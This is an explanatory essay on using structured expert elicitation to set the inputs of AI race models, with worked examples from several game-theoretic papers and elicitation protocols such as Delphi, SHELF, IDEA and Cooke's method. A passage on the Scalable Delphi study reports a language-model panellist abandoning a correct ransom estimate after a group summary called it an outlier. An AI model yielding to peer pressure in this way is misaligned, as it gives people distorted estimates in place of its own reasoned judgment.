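# Using structured expert elicitation to set the ranges of inputs in AI race models

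## What does an AI race model need to be told, and why ask experts?

An AI race model is a formal model in which competing developers, whether companies or states, trade speed against safety and share some risk of disaster. Economists, philosophers and defence analysts use such models to work out when rivals would cut corners, when they would hold back, and which policies might change their choice. The modeller must first supply some numbers, called inputs or parameters. Four kinds recur: what winning is worth to each side, how long a lead lasts, how much safety effort lowers the risk of disaster, and how much risk a rival will accept. Nobody can measure these directly, since no race to build AI more capable than people has finished. Modellers mostly assume values, borrow them or leave the inputs as algebraic symbols. They could also use a fixed, recorded procedure to ask experts for plausible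 ranges.

### The rules of a race

Later race models often draw on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 technical report; 2016 journal article). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which represents how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that ruins every team.

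A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a rival's safe victory is as good as the team's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. The last input is µ, the maximum capability a team can draw at random. When µ is small, the teams are close together and skimping slightly on safety can decide the race.

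Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the two outcomes differ in value by e and both require that the AI works. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), and if µ/(en) exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

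With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity (e) at its maximum of 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5 and so a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity is halved, both teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the chances of disaster at the same two values of enmity are about 67% and 42%. Less enmity means less risk in every version of the model, whatever values one believes. The size of the effect depends on e and µ, and neither value can be derived from the model.

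### A two-option example

A smaller case shows where each input enters. It is an invented illustration with invented numbers, and it comes from no published model.

A developer can work carefully or cut corners. Let d be the chance of disaster, p the developer's chance of winning and e its enmity. A disaster hurts everyone, whoever wins, so the developer's expected payoff is

(1 − d)(1 − e(1 − p)).

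The first bracket is the chance of avoiding disaster. The second averages a payoff of 1 for winning and 1 − e for losing. Careful work gives p = 0.5 and d = 0.05. Cutting corners raises p to 0.7 and d to 0.15. The payoffs are then:

- careful work: 0.95 × (1 − 0.5e) = 0.95 − 0.475e
- cutting corners: 0.85 × (1 − 0.3e) = 0.85 − 0.255e

At zero enmity, careful work is ahead of cutting corners by 0.10, which is the added risk of disaster. Each unit of enmity reduces that margin by 0.22, so the two options are equal at e = 0.10/0.22, or about 0.45. A developer with an enmity of 0.3 therefore does better by working carefully (0.81 against 0.77), while one with an enmity of 0.6 does better by cutting corners (0.70 against 0.67).

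The value of winning enters the model as e. How long a lead lasts affects p, because the rise from 0.5 to 0.7 assumes that the time gained by cutting corners remains at the finish. If rivals make up half of that time and p rises only to 0.6, the developer benefits from cutting corners only when enmity is above about 0.74. The safety yield, meaning how much a given amount of safety work lowers the risk of disaster, enters as the gap between the two values of d. If p still rose to 0.7 but careful work lowered the risk only to 0.10, the developer would give up less safety by hurrying, and the threshold would drop to about 0.26.

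The rival's risk tolerance is harder to see in the formula. Risk tolerance is the highest probability of disaster a player would accept for a stated gain in its chance of winning. In the example it follows from enmity. For a rise in p from 0.5 to 0.7, a developer with e = 0.5 would accept a disaster risk of up to about 16%, and one with e = 1 up to about 32%. But both values of p assume a careful rival. Suppose instead that the rival cuts corners and that one reckless developer is enough to bring the risk to 0.15. A developer that stays careful now wins with probability 0.3, and cutting corners too would raise that to 0.5 without adding to the risk. It would then cut corners if it had any enmity above zero. So a developer's best choice can depend on its guess about the rival's risk tolerance.

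Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, reach a similar rule for two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B, and if either country accelerates, both lose c. Let x be the chance that a country at the ordinary pace still comes first against an accelerating rival. When (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does. When c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the problem becomes whether each country can trust the other to hold back.

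Putting the invented numbers into this rule (x = 0.3, A − B = e, c = 0.10) gives a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.45 from the first formula. The difference comes from how the two models treat disaster. Abraham and colleagues subtract a fixed cost, while in the two-option example a disaster destroys whatever each side would otherwise have had, so a developer that hates losing the race has less for a disaster to destroy. Because both models use the same inputs, more accurate inputs would not remove the difference.

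Other models use much the same inputs under different names. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies an agreement between rival powers. It takes as inputs the value of winning relative to keeping the agreement, the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and the probability that the first side to break the agreement wins the race that follows. That last probability stays near 0.5 if the other side detects violations quickly, and could be much higher if it detects them late.

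### How modellers set the inputs today

Some modellers leave the inputs as symbols instead of supplying numbers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster. The paper divides the possible input values into regions by which outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are equilibria in between.

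The borders between the model's regions are exact. Two firms that are level with the safety frontier do at least as well by pacing forever as by racing forever once the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of development, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If safety moves at half of top speed and racing raises profits by 10% a year, the border is at a hazard of 5% a year. Deriving this formula requires no assumptions about the real industry's numbers, but working out which region the industry is in requires values for the hazard, g and α − β. A web app from the research group Modeling Cooperation similarly lets the public set a race model's inputs for two scenarios and compare the results.

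Modellers also take input values from surveys. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. It varies the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty of the technology, but fixes the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 15%, a compromise among results from surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction were often around 5%, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad, and an earlier survey reported a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. These surveys asked about AI's effects in general, not about the risk that a state runs by racing when it could have paused, which is the risk that the 15%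 is meant to represent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives the most detailed numbers. In its model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab picks a constant share of its computing power for research that makes models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. More capability research means an earlier finish but less safety knowledge at each dangerous level of capability. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out what all three stand to gain.

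If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. With Gan's numbers, a lab that finishes a year before two rivals who tie has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three finish together. Each lab therefore keeps the whole benefit of its own speed, while its rivals bear most of the added danger. In the main calibration, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research shares, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

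Gan is unusually open about where the inputs come from, and sets out in a table which of them rest on somebody's judgment, which are assumptions and which come from fitting. The main ones are:

| Status | Inputs |
|---|---|
| One group's judgment | A full-speed takeoff of 18 months; a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed; 40% under a regulatory regime that caps risk; three companies |
| Assumed | Half of computing power on capability research when labs race, 5% on safety; computing power that doubles every six months; a prize worth half of what the industry stands to gain; a discount rate of 0.25% a month; three quarters of the hazard in the upper half of the capability scale |
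| Fitted | The overall level of hazard (to the 75%); the safety yield (to the 40%); the productivity of research (to the 18 months); how strongly a head start improves the odds of the prize (to the 50% research share) |

The fitted values contain no observation of any lab, although they look the most like measurements and Gan prints some of them to six decimal places. One example is the sensitivity of the prize to a head start. At the assumed research share, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, so a lab that doesn't wait must have a strong reason to hurry. Impatience and indifference to the others' losses account for only 0.75 points, and Gan sets the sensitivity at whatever value accounts for the remaining 7.5. If labs would really spend less than half of their computing power on capability research, the fitted sensitivity is too high. The 18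 months and the 75% for racing labs are inputs that the fitting is made to reproduce, so they are not findings. The model computes only the contrast with the common rule.

The first row of the table comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI. The group described itself as "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe, and gave the numbers "for the sake of example". The post presents them as the findings of imaginary risk assessors to show how a regulator might turn such findings into a monthly limit on risk. Gan says explicitly that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

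Gan also treats 75% as the upper end of a range and repeats the main calculations at 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's figure for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. These figures come from different questions, which is part of the problem with borrowing them. The choice matters because the explanation of why labs race changes between the two ends of the range.

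### What asking experts adds

So each of these inputs already rests on someone's judgment, whether the modeller's, that of a group writing for another purpose, or that of survey respondents who answered a different question. Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for obtaining experts' judgments of uncertain quantities. The organisers decide in advance whom to ask, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers, and they keep a record that others can check. An ordinary survey may do some of this, but elicitation differs in having experts estimate the exact quantity the model needs and state how unsure they are.

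Experts supply an elicited range, which is an interval that an expert or a panel gives for an input, with a stated chance of containing the true value. For instance, an expert might say with 80% confidence that a full-speed takeoff would take between 6 and 48 months. In the two-option example, a range for enmity of 0.6 to 0.9 would be enough to conclude that the developer cuts corners. A range of 0.3 to 0.6 would leave the question open because it contains the threshold. A single best guess of 0.5 would hide this uncertainty, since it falls on the side of cutting corners and doesn't show how near the threshold is.

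There are serious reasons not to rely on ranges elicited from experts. Experts on advanced AI have had little chance to learn from their errors, because most of the events in question have not happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also describes strong framing effects in expert surveys, meaning that answers change with the wording of the question. It reports that in 2022 the median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all tasks, by 2060. A similar survey a year later gave 2047. Some of that shift may be sensible learning from new AI systems, but a modeller who had treated the first date as fixed would have been using one 13 years later than the next survey's median.

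Race inputs are also subject to what decision theorists call deep uncertainty, meaning that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. All three are in dispute here. Two reasonable formulas gave different thresholds from the same inputs, and a range for one input cannot account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Published figures for the chance of catastrophe run from 5% to 75%, and enmity depends on how people value outcomes.

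*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post from a project that maps debates about the dangers of advanced AI, concedes that long-range forecasts in the field are extremely unreliable. It argues that decisions rest on implicit probabilities anyway, so it is better to make them explicit. That seems right for race models. A modeller who doesn't ask experts still has to choose values for d and e, and usually ends up using one person's guess with no range around it. This makes elicitation worth doing, but evidence is needed to tell whether the ranges will be accurate.

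Searches up to early December 2026 found no published study in which experts supplied all of a race model's inputs under a structured protocol, so the evidence has to come from partial cases. Experts have often answered questions about other parts of AI's future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists several major surveys on questions such as when high-level machine intelligence will arrive and how much AI will have changed society by 2040.

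The closest existing work is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), on how much language models add to the risk in particular scenarios of harm. For every parameter of a risk model, experts give a best guess and an interval with their own level of confidence. They follow a modified Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees the group's replies in between. The same experts stay for the whole exercise because working through one parameter helps them judge the next. A race model could use this design almost unchanged. However, the intervals cover only the experts' uncertainty within the model and leave out any doubt about the model itself. The model also contains no rivals, so the experts never had to judge what an opponent wants or would risk.

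*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders of computer systems, in which an AI lab decides how long defenders have a new model before attackers can use it too. The inputs include the rates at which each side finds flaws, writes attacks or produces repairs with the model's help, and these come from a simulated Delphi panel of language models. Landolt and colleagues then check their conclusion, that early access for defenders is best, across the whole range of the panel's answers. A race modeller would want to copy that check. However, the game has no second AI developer, and agreement among language models is weak evidence of what human specialists would say.

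The project behind *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* ran into difficulty before it asked for any numbers. Its researchers wanted to know whether experts meant the same things by the same words, so they tried a method in which people sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. At the time of the post, they had tried it only among themselves. They worried that a date or a probability means little if respondents have different events in mind. Race model terms such as "enmity" and "a lead" would be at least as easy to misread as the terms on their cards.

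## How is a symbol in a model turned into a question an expert can answer?

An expert cannot give a value for "a lead" until the modeller has explained what would count as an answer. Decision analysts check their questions by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but cannot guess what the questioner had in mind. The question is precise enough if the clairvoyant could reply with a number without first asking "which labs?" or "ahead in what?". If the question leaves such points open, two experts may settle them differently, and their disagreement will look like uncertainty about the world.

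The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which uses expert judgment in its risk assessments, applies much the same test in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*. It calls a quantity well defined if someone could, at least in principle, determine it in a way that would make the assessors sure to agree on the answer. In practice, this means naming a procedure that would settle the answer, along with the time, the place or population, and the conditions. A companion document, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, adds that the wording should suit the experts' own language and specify the units.

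Suppose a modeller wants to know the length of the lead. "How far ahead is the leading lab?" fails the test, because labs can be ahead in released models, unreleased models, computing power or sales, and the order may differ each time. A better (invented) version would be:

"On 31 December 2027, an evaluator runs one named set of software tasks on every model that any US or Chinese developer has finished training, released or not. The leader is the developer with the highest score, and the runner-up is the developer with the next highest. How many months before the runner-up did the leader reach the runner-up's best score?"

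The clairvoyant could answer this question immediately, but making it this precise creates problems. A lead on software tasks may not be the lead that decides the race, and the measured gap disappears if both developers score close to 100%. Outsiders may also never see the unreleased models, so nobody could check the experts' accuracy. Restricting the question to released models would solve that, but a lab that withheld its best model would then look slower than it is.

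### Asking about consequences

Some inputs are so abstract that they are hard to estimate however the question is worded. One example is κ in Gan's model, which measures how sensitive the prize is to a head start. Its unit is "per month", and hardly anyone has an opinion about its value. The modeller can instead use indirect elicitation, which means asking experts about an effect of κ and working out κ from their answers.

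In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by exp(κ). The modeller could therefore ask: "If one lab finishes the takeoff period twelve months before two rivals that finish together, what is the chance that it has the largest AI revenue of the three two years later?" If the expert's answer is p, then

κ = ln(2p/(1 − p))/12.

An answer of 55% gives a κ of 0.075, the value Gan uses. An expert who answers with a range of 45% to 75% gives a κ range of about 0.041 to 0.149, even if they have never heard of κ.

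Most written advice favours asking experts about observable quantities. *Review of SEE guidelines* compares published guidelines, five of which recommend this. One advises against asking for model parameters directly, while three others allow it if the experts understand the parameter well enough. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking for proportions and frequencies rather than odds ratios and variances, but notes that there is little empirical evidence that people answer such questions better. The case for indirect questions rests mainly on the experience of people who run elicitations.

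AI forecasters already break large questions into smaller ones about observable quantities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, wrote three scenarios for AI and US–China tensions. It then picked measures that its 1,000 volunteer forecasters could predict, such as the level of trade between the two countries and the size of Defense Department AI grants (Axios, *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, 2020). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar attempt, which used questions about research, company valuations and hiring to learn whether AI-driven research will cause an explosion in capabilities. A race modeller also needs a formula connecting the observable quantities to the model's input. If the model is too complicated for a formula, a computer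 can search for input values whose simulated consequences match the experts' answers, as in *Simulation-based prior knowledge elicitation for parametric Bayesian models*.

The result depends on how good that connection is. Suppose an expert thinks a developer would accept a disaster risk of up to 20%, instead of 5%, to raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. The two-option formula in the previous section converts this answer to an enmity of 0.64. The rule from Abraham and colleagues, which subtracts a fixed amount for disaster, converts it to 0.75. An input obtained indirectly is therefore specific to the model that produced it, and another modeller should reuse the expert's original answer, not the computed value.

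### One observation, two unknowns

Even a perfect observation may not be enough to work out an input. Imagine that someone could watch three labs race and see that each spends half of its computing power on capability research, as Gan assumes. In equilibrium, this fixes

κ × prize share = (V − Nr)/(N − 1).

Here V is the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove, N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The prize share is the part of the industry's total stake that goes only to the winner. With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is (0.0825 − 0.0075)/2, or 0.0375 a month.

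The labs' speed doesn't reveal how to split that product. Labs may hurry because a head start matters a great deal in a contest for a modest prize, or because it matters a little in a contest for an enormous one. Gan sets the prize share at half by assumption, and only then can κ be 0.075. Other splits fit the same racing speed equally well:

| Prize share | κ per month | Chance of winning with a year's head start | Rivals' response if one lab slows slightly |
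|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.150 | 75% | Speed up |
| 50% | 0.075 | 55% | No change |
| 75% | 0.050 | 48% | Slow down |

The last column follows from a condition that Gan derives for small changes. With three labs, rivals slow down in response to one lab's restraint if the prize is more than three times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins, that is, if the prize share is above one half. Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold. So two modellers could agree about how fast the labs are racing and still disagree about whether a cautious lab makes its rivals more or less cautious.

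The missing information has to come from elsewhere, and the question about a twelve-month head start is one way to get it. In the model, an answer of 65% means that rivals speed up, and an answer of 50% means that they slow down. Few experts would guess that their answer determines this. A range of 45% to 75% leaves even the direction of the rivals' response open.

### Questions that begin with "if"

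Many inputs to a race model are conditional. A typical question is, "If the leader spends a year on safety work, what is the chance that it is still ahead at the end of the year?" This question is imprecise because the answer depends on what the rivals do that year, which in turn depends on what the leader does.

In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its research share from 50% to 5%, the other two cut theirs only to 44%. If it cuts its share almost to zero, they cut theirs to 35%. An expert who assumes the rivals will carry on as before will give the leader a worse chance than one who assumes they will ease off, even if the two agree about everything else. The expert may also allow for the rivals' reaction when the model already computes it, so that it is counted twice. The safest wording specifies what every lab does: "Suppose the leader cuts its research share to 5% for a year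 and both rivals stay at 50%." The organisers can repeat the question with the rivals at 35%, then use the model to work out which case would occur.

A harder problem is that an expert who imagines hearing about a pause will sensibly revise other beliefs too, because the pause is evidence about the lab's situation. Its staff might have seen something alarming, or it might be so far ahead that it can stop without losing its lead.

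An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Without a pause, the risk of disaster is 40% if control is hard and 4% if it is easy, and a pause halves the risk in both cases. Labs can partly tell which case they are in, so they pause 60% of the time if control is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. An expert who is told that labs paused should therefore raise the chance that control is hard from 50% to 75%, which puts the risk of disaster at 15.5%. If told that labs did not pause, the expert should lower that chance to 33%, which puts the risk at 16%. An expert who answered both conditional questions correctly would seem to think that pausing does almost nothing, when it halves the risk.

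The modeller wants to know the effect of a pause, but experts may also treat the pause as evidence of what the lab knows. One remedy is to give a reason for the pause that is unrelated to that knowledge, such as a court order in a separate dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has a related difficulty. For many of its questions in May and June 2026, the institute asked forecasters to consider specific scenarios for AI progress, and it describes the answers as only "partially" identifying the additional risk from rapid progress. A world with rapid AI progress probably differs from a slower one in other ways that affect the risk.

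### Ranges that cannot all be true together

Even when experts have given a range for every input, some combinations of values within those ranges may not make sense. In Gan's high case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 40% under regulation. In the low case, it is 25% at full speed and 10% under regulation. If a modeller recorded these as two separate ranges, 25% to 75% and 10% to 40%, the model could combine 25% at full speed with 40% under regulation. Nobody proposed that combination, in which regulation makes catastrophe more likely. Gan avoids it by having regulation remove the same proportion of the cumulative hazard in both cases.

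Other contradictions are harder to spot. If an expert gives a lab with a twelve-month head start a 40% chance of winning, the implied κ is about 0.024. The prize share would then have to be an impossible 156% to reproduce the assumed racing speed. Gan also finds that no value of κ supports a 50% research share if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Each of those values might fall well within an honest expert's range.

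O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, advises organisers to ask whether learning the true value of one quantity would change an expert's beliefs about another. If it would not, the two are independent for that expert, like the dates of the next British general election and the next total lunar eclipse visible from O'Hagan's home. Separate ranges are enough for independent inputs, but race inputs are often dependent. For example, an expert who learned that safety work is much less productive than expected would probably also raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

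For dependent inputs, the organisers can ask for a conditional median. The expert gives a middle estimate for the safety yield, then gives another assuming an unusually short takeoff. Alternatively, the organisers can ask for a concordance probability, the chance that two quantities both turn out above the expert's medians or both below. Independent quantities would give a value of 50%, and higher values mean the two tend to move together.

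With three or more inputs, even these answers can conflict. Suppose an expert gives a 75% chance that takeoff length and lead length fall on the same side of their medians, and 75% for takeoff length and safety yield. The chance that lead length and safety yield fall on opposite sides can then be at most 50%, because whenever they do, takeoff length must be on the opposite side from one of them, and each of those mismatches has only a 25% chance. An expert who puts this chance at 75% has contradicted the earlier answers, and the organisers have to help resolve the conflict. O'Hagan warns that conditional judgments are appreciably harder than ordinary ones, and that almost no research shows which kinds people make most reliably. O'Hagan also warns that fitting a standard joint distribution becomes unreliable beyond four or five quantities, and Gan's model has more than a dozen inputs.

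O'Hagan also suggests avoiding the dependence by choosing different quantities, which he calls elaboration. For a British project on long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in 2035, he asked for the percentage change in the rate of illness rather than the number of cases. He then calculated the number of cases by combining the answer with the existing rate and the projected population, for which data were available. A race modeller could likewise ask for the risk at full speed and the proportion of that risk that regulation would remove. Experts may well regard these two quantities as independent, and their ranges would no longer include impossible combinations of values.

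### How wording has gone wrong

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey, gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of progress by then. A footnote described the answers in a third way, as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid".

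The blogger titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, shows how far apart these quantities can be. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the chance of most panellists choosing "rapid" is 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 36%. Suppose instead that the expert expects 49 of 57 panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The institute scored answers by their squared error, so the best reply is the weighted average, about 21 panellists or 37%. If it had used absolute error, the best reply would have been 13 panellists.

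Few respondents are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and one respondent with a strong forecasting record later admitted misreading it. The 23% therefore probably combines answers to different questions, and no correction can recover the experts' probability of rapid progress from it.

The institute asked respondents to predict the panel's votes because it can count those votes and score the forecasts, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that this separates a stubborn expert's own view from the panel's. titotal replied that a single number cannot do this, because someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may be unsure about AI or may think the panellists will answer at random. The institute corrected the wording of its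 report, though Karger maintained that the problem did not greatly affect the main findings.

titotal's remedy is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, and to add separate questions about the panel's verdict that the institute can score. Race modellers will meet the same temptation, since a future panel's vote is an easy way to make a vague term such as "uncontrolled race" countable.

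The other failure involved a number that seems much simpler, the size of a ransom. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of language models repeat an elicitation that Barrett and colleagues had run with human experts on how AI would help ransomware gangs. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. Respondents had to estimate the mean ransom across all successful attacks. They could start from $550,000, the average among victims who pay, or from $165,000, the average over all victims (30% of $550,000).

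As intended, the human experts estimated the amount paid by victims who pay. Four of the five panellists in each AI panel estimated the average over all victims, arguably the more literal reading of the question. At the lowest level of AI help, the human median was $550,000, while the AI panels' medians were $180,000 and $175,000. A risk model that multiplied either AI median by the 30% payment rate would account twice for the victims who refuse to pay, and would give about $50,000 per attack instead of $165,000.

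Group feedback made the error worse. One panellist based on the model Claude Opus 4.1 read the question as intended and answered $575,000, but cut its answer to $275,000 after a summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its figure and suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

When Lorenz and Fritz stated explicitly that the amount was conditional on payment, every AI panellist's first estimate at the lowest level of AI help came within 6% of $550,000. At the highest level, the rewording raised the Opus panel's median from $575,000 to $1 million, compared with a human median of $750,000. This reversed one of the apparent disagreements, because the Opus panel had looked less worried than the humans about highly capable AI but was in fact more worried.

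Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' intermediate reasoning, because the $165,000 never appeared in the Opus panellists' written justifications. Human experts leave no such record, so organisers can ask them to restate the question in their own words and show any arithmetic. They can also test the wording on a few people before the main panel sees it. In slides published by the US National Academies, the risk analyst Granger Morgan advises going through several versions of the questions and their format.

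### Experts who reject the model

Better wording will not help if an expert thinks the model itself is wrong. Someone who believes that AI development has no finish line cannot sincerely put a value on crossing it first. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project faced this problem on a larger scale. Its researchers noted that the usual procedure, in which experts check a model's structure and then assign probabilities to its parts, works when the structure is not in dispute. The structure is often disputed in AI safety, so they planned to represent competing structures side by side and to treat doubt about their own model as a further uncertainty.

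They also pointed out that if a question relies on a concept that only people already worried about AI find meaningful, others cannot usefully answer it, and the results will lean towards the worried. The same selection effect could make a panel unrepresentative if it includes only experts who are comfortable putting a number on enmity. However, the project's researchers saw some objections as useful information. If an expert says that the growth of computing hardware depends on whether AI speeds up the economy, the modeller learns about a link missing from the model as well as a number.

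Indirect questions make it easier to include sceptics. An expert who doesn't believe that anyone can win an AI race can still estimate the probability that, of three companies, the one given a twelve-month head start will have the most revenue. An answer of one third means that the head start gives no advantage, so κ is zero. An expert who expects followers to copy the leader cheaply and overtake it might give a lower answer, which would require a negative κ. Gan's model does not allow this, so the modeller should record the answer as an objection to the model's structure rather than trim it to the nearest permitted value.

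## Which elicitation protocol suits race inputs?

An elicitation protocol fixes in advance whether the experts may talk to each other, whether anyone sees who gave which answer, and how the organisers combine the answers into one range. The four best-known protocols are Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's classical model. Researchers have used such methods mostly for subjects like volcanoes, melting ice sheets and food-borne disease, where no rival is trying to stay unpredictable.

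In an OECD chapter on collecting expert judgment about AI, Baret, Révai and colleagues describe protocols ranging from experts talking until they agree to organisers averaging the answers of experts who never meet. The chapter recommends discussion for small, mixed groups facing a few complex questions, and averaging for large panels or long lists of questions. Race inputs fit neither description well because they involve many complex questions.

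### Four sets of rules

Suppose six experts have to estimate how many months the leading AI developer will be ahead of the runner-up at the end of 2027.

Under Delphi, which RAND developed in the 1950s, each expert submits an answer with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. The organisers then usually take the mean or median. If five experts say 3 to 8 months and the sixth says 20, the others can read why the sixth expects such a long lead. They do not know whether the argument came from a laboratory director or a junior analyst, so they have to judge it on its merits.

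SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework that O'Hagan helped to develop, brings the experts together with a trained facilitator. The experts first write down their judgments privately, then see everyone's and discuss the differences. The group then agrees on one probability distribution, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The experts don't have to adopt it as their personal view. The facilitator tests the distribution by checking what it implies, for example by asking whether the group really sees only a 5% chance of a lead longer than 14 months.

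IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the question alone and gives four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. The experts then discuss the results to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, without trying to reach agreement. Afterwards they answer again in private, and the organisers average the second answers.

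Because IDEA lets experts choose their own confidence levels, the organisers have to convert the ranges to a common level before averaging them, usually by stretching each side in proportion. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 6 months for a lead, with 60% confidence that it is between 3 and 12 months. To get a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 1.5, which gives 1.5 to 15 months. If the expert had been only 40% confident in the original range, the new lower limit would be below zero, which is impossible for a lead measured from first place to second.

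Cooke's classical model doesn't require experts to discuss their answers. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every target question and for a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. The organisers score the experts on the seed questions and give better scorers more weight on the target questions. IDEA can weight its experts the same way if they also answer seed questions.

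### Cooke's calibration score

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% in the highest. The calibration score measures how surprising the actual shares would be if that were so. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula. With s for the actual share in each bin and p for the expected share, the information statistic is

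I = sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p).

Suppose that an expert answers ten seed questions and the truths fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across the bins. Six of the ten true values are then outside the expert's 90% ranges, when about one should be. The calculation is:

- I = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or about 0.75
- twice the number of seeds times I = 20 × 0.75, or about 15
- the chance of a value at least that high, on a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, is about 0.002.

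That last number, a p-value, is the calibration score. A second expert, with 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values in the four bins, scores 0.83, about 460 times the first expert's score. The score is very sensitive to single answers. If one of the second expert's true values moves from the second bin to the first, the score drops from 0.83 to 0.31.

An expert could do fairly well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score. The information score measures how concentrated an expert's probability is, compared with a flat spread over an interval slightly wider than all the experts' answers. But calibration affects the product much more. Even if the first expert's information score were twice the second's, the first would receive only 0.4% of the weight. The method can also drop experts whose calibration is below a cut-off, which the organisers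 choose to maximise the combined panel's score on the seeds.

### Do the weights improve the answer?

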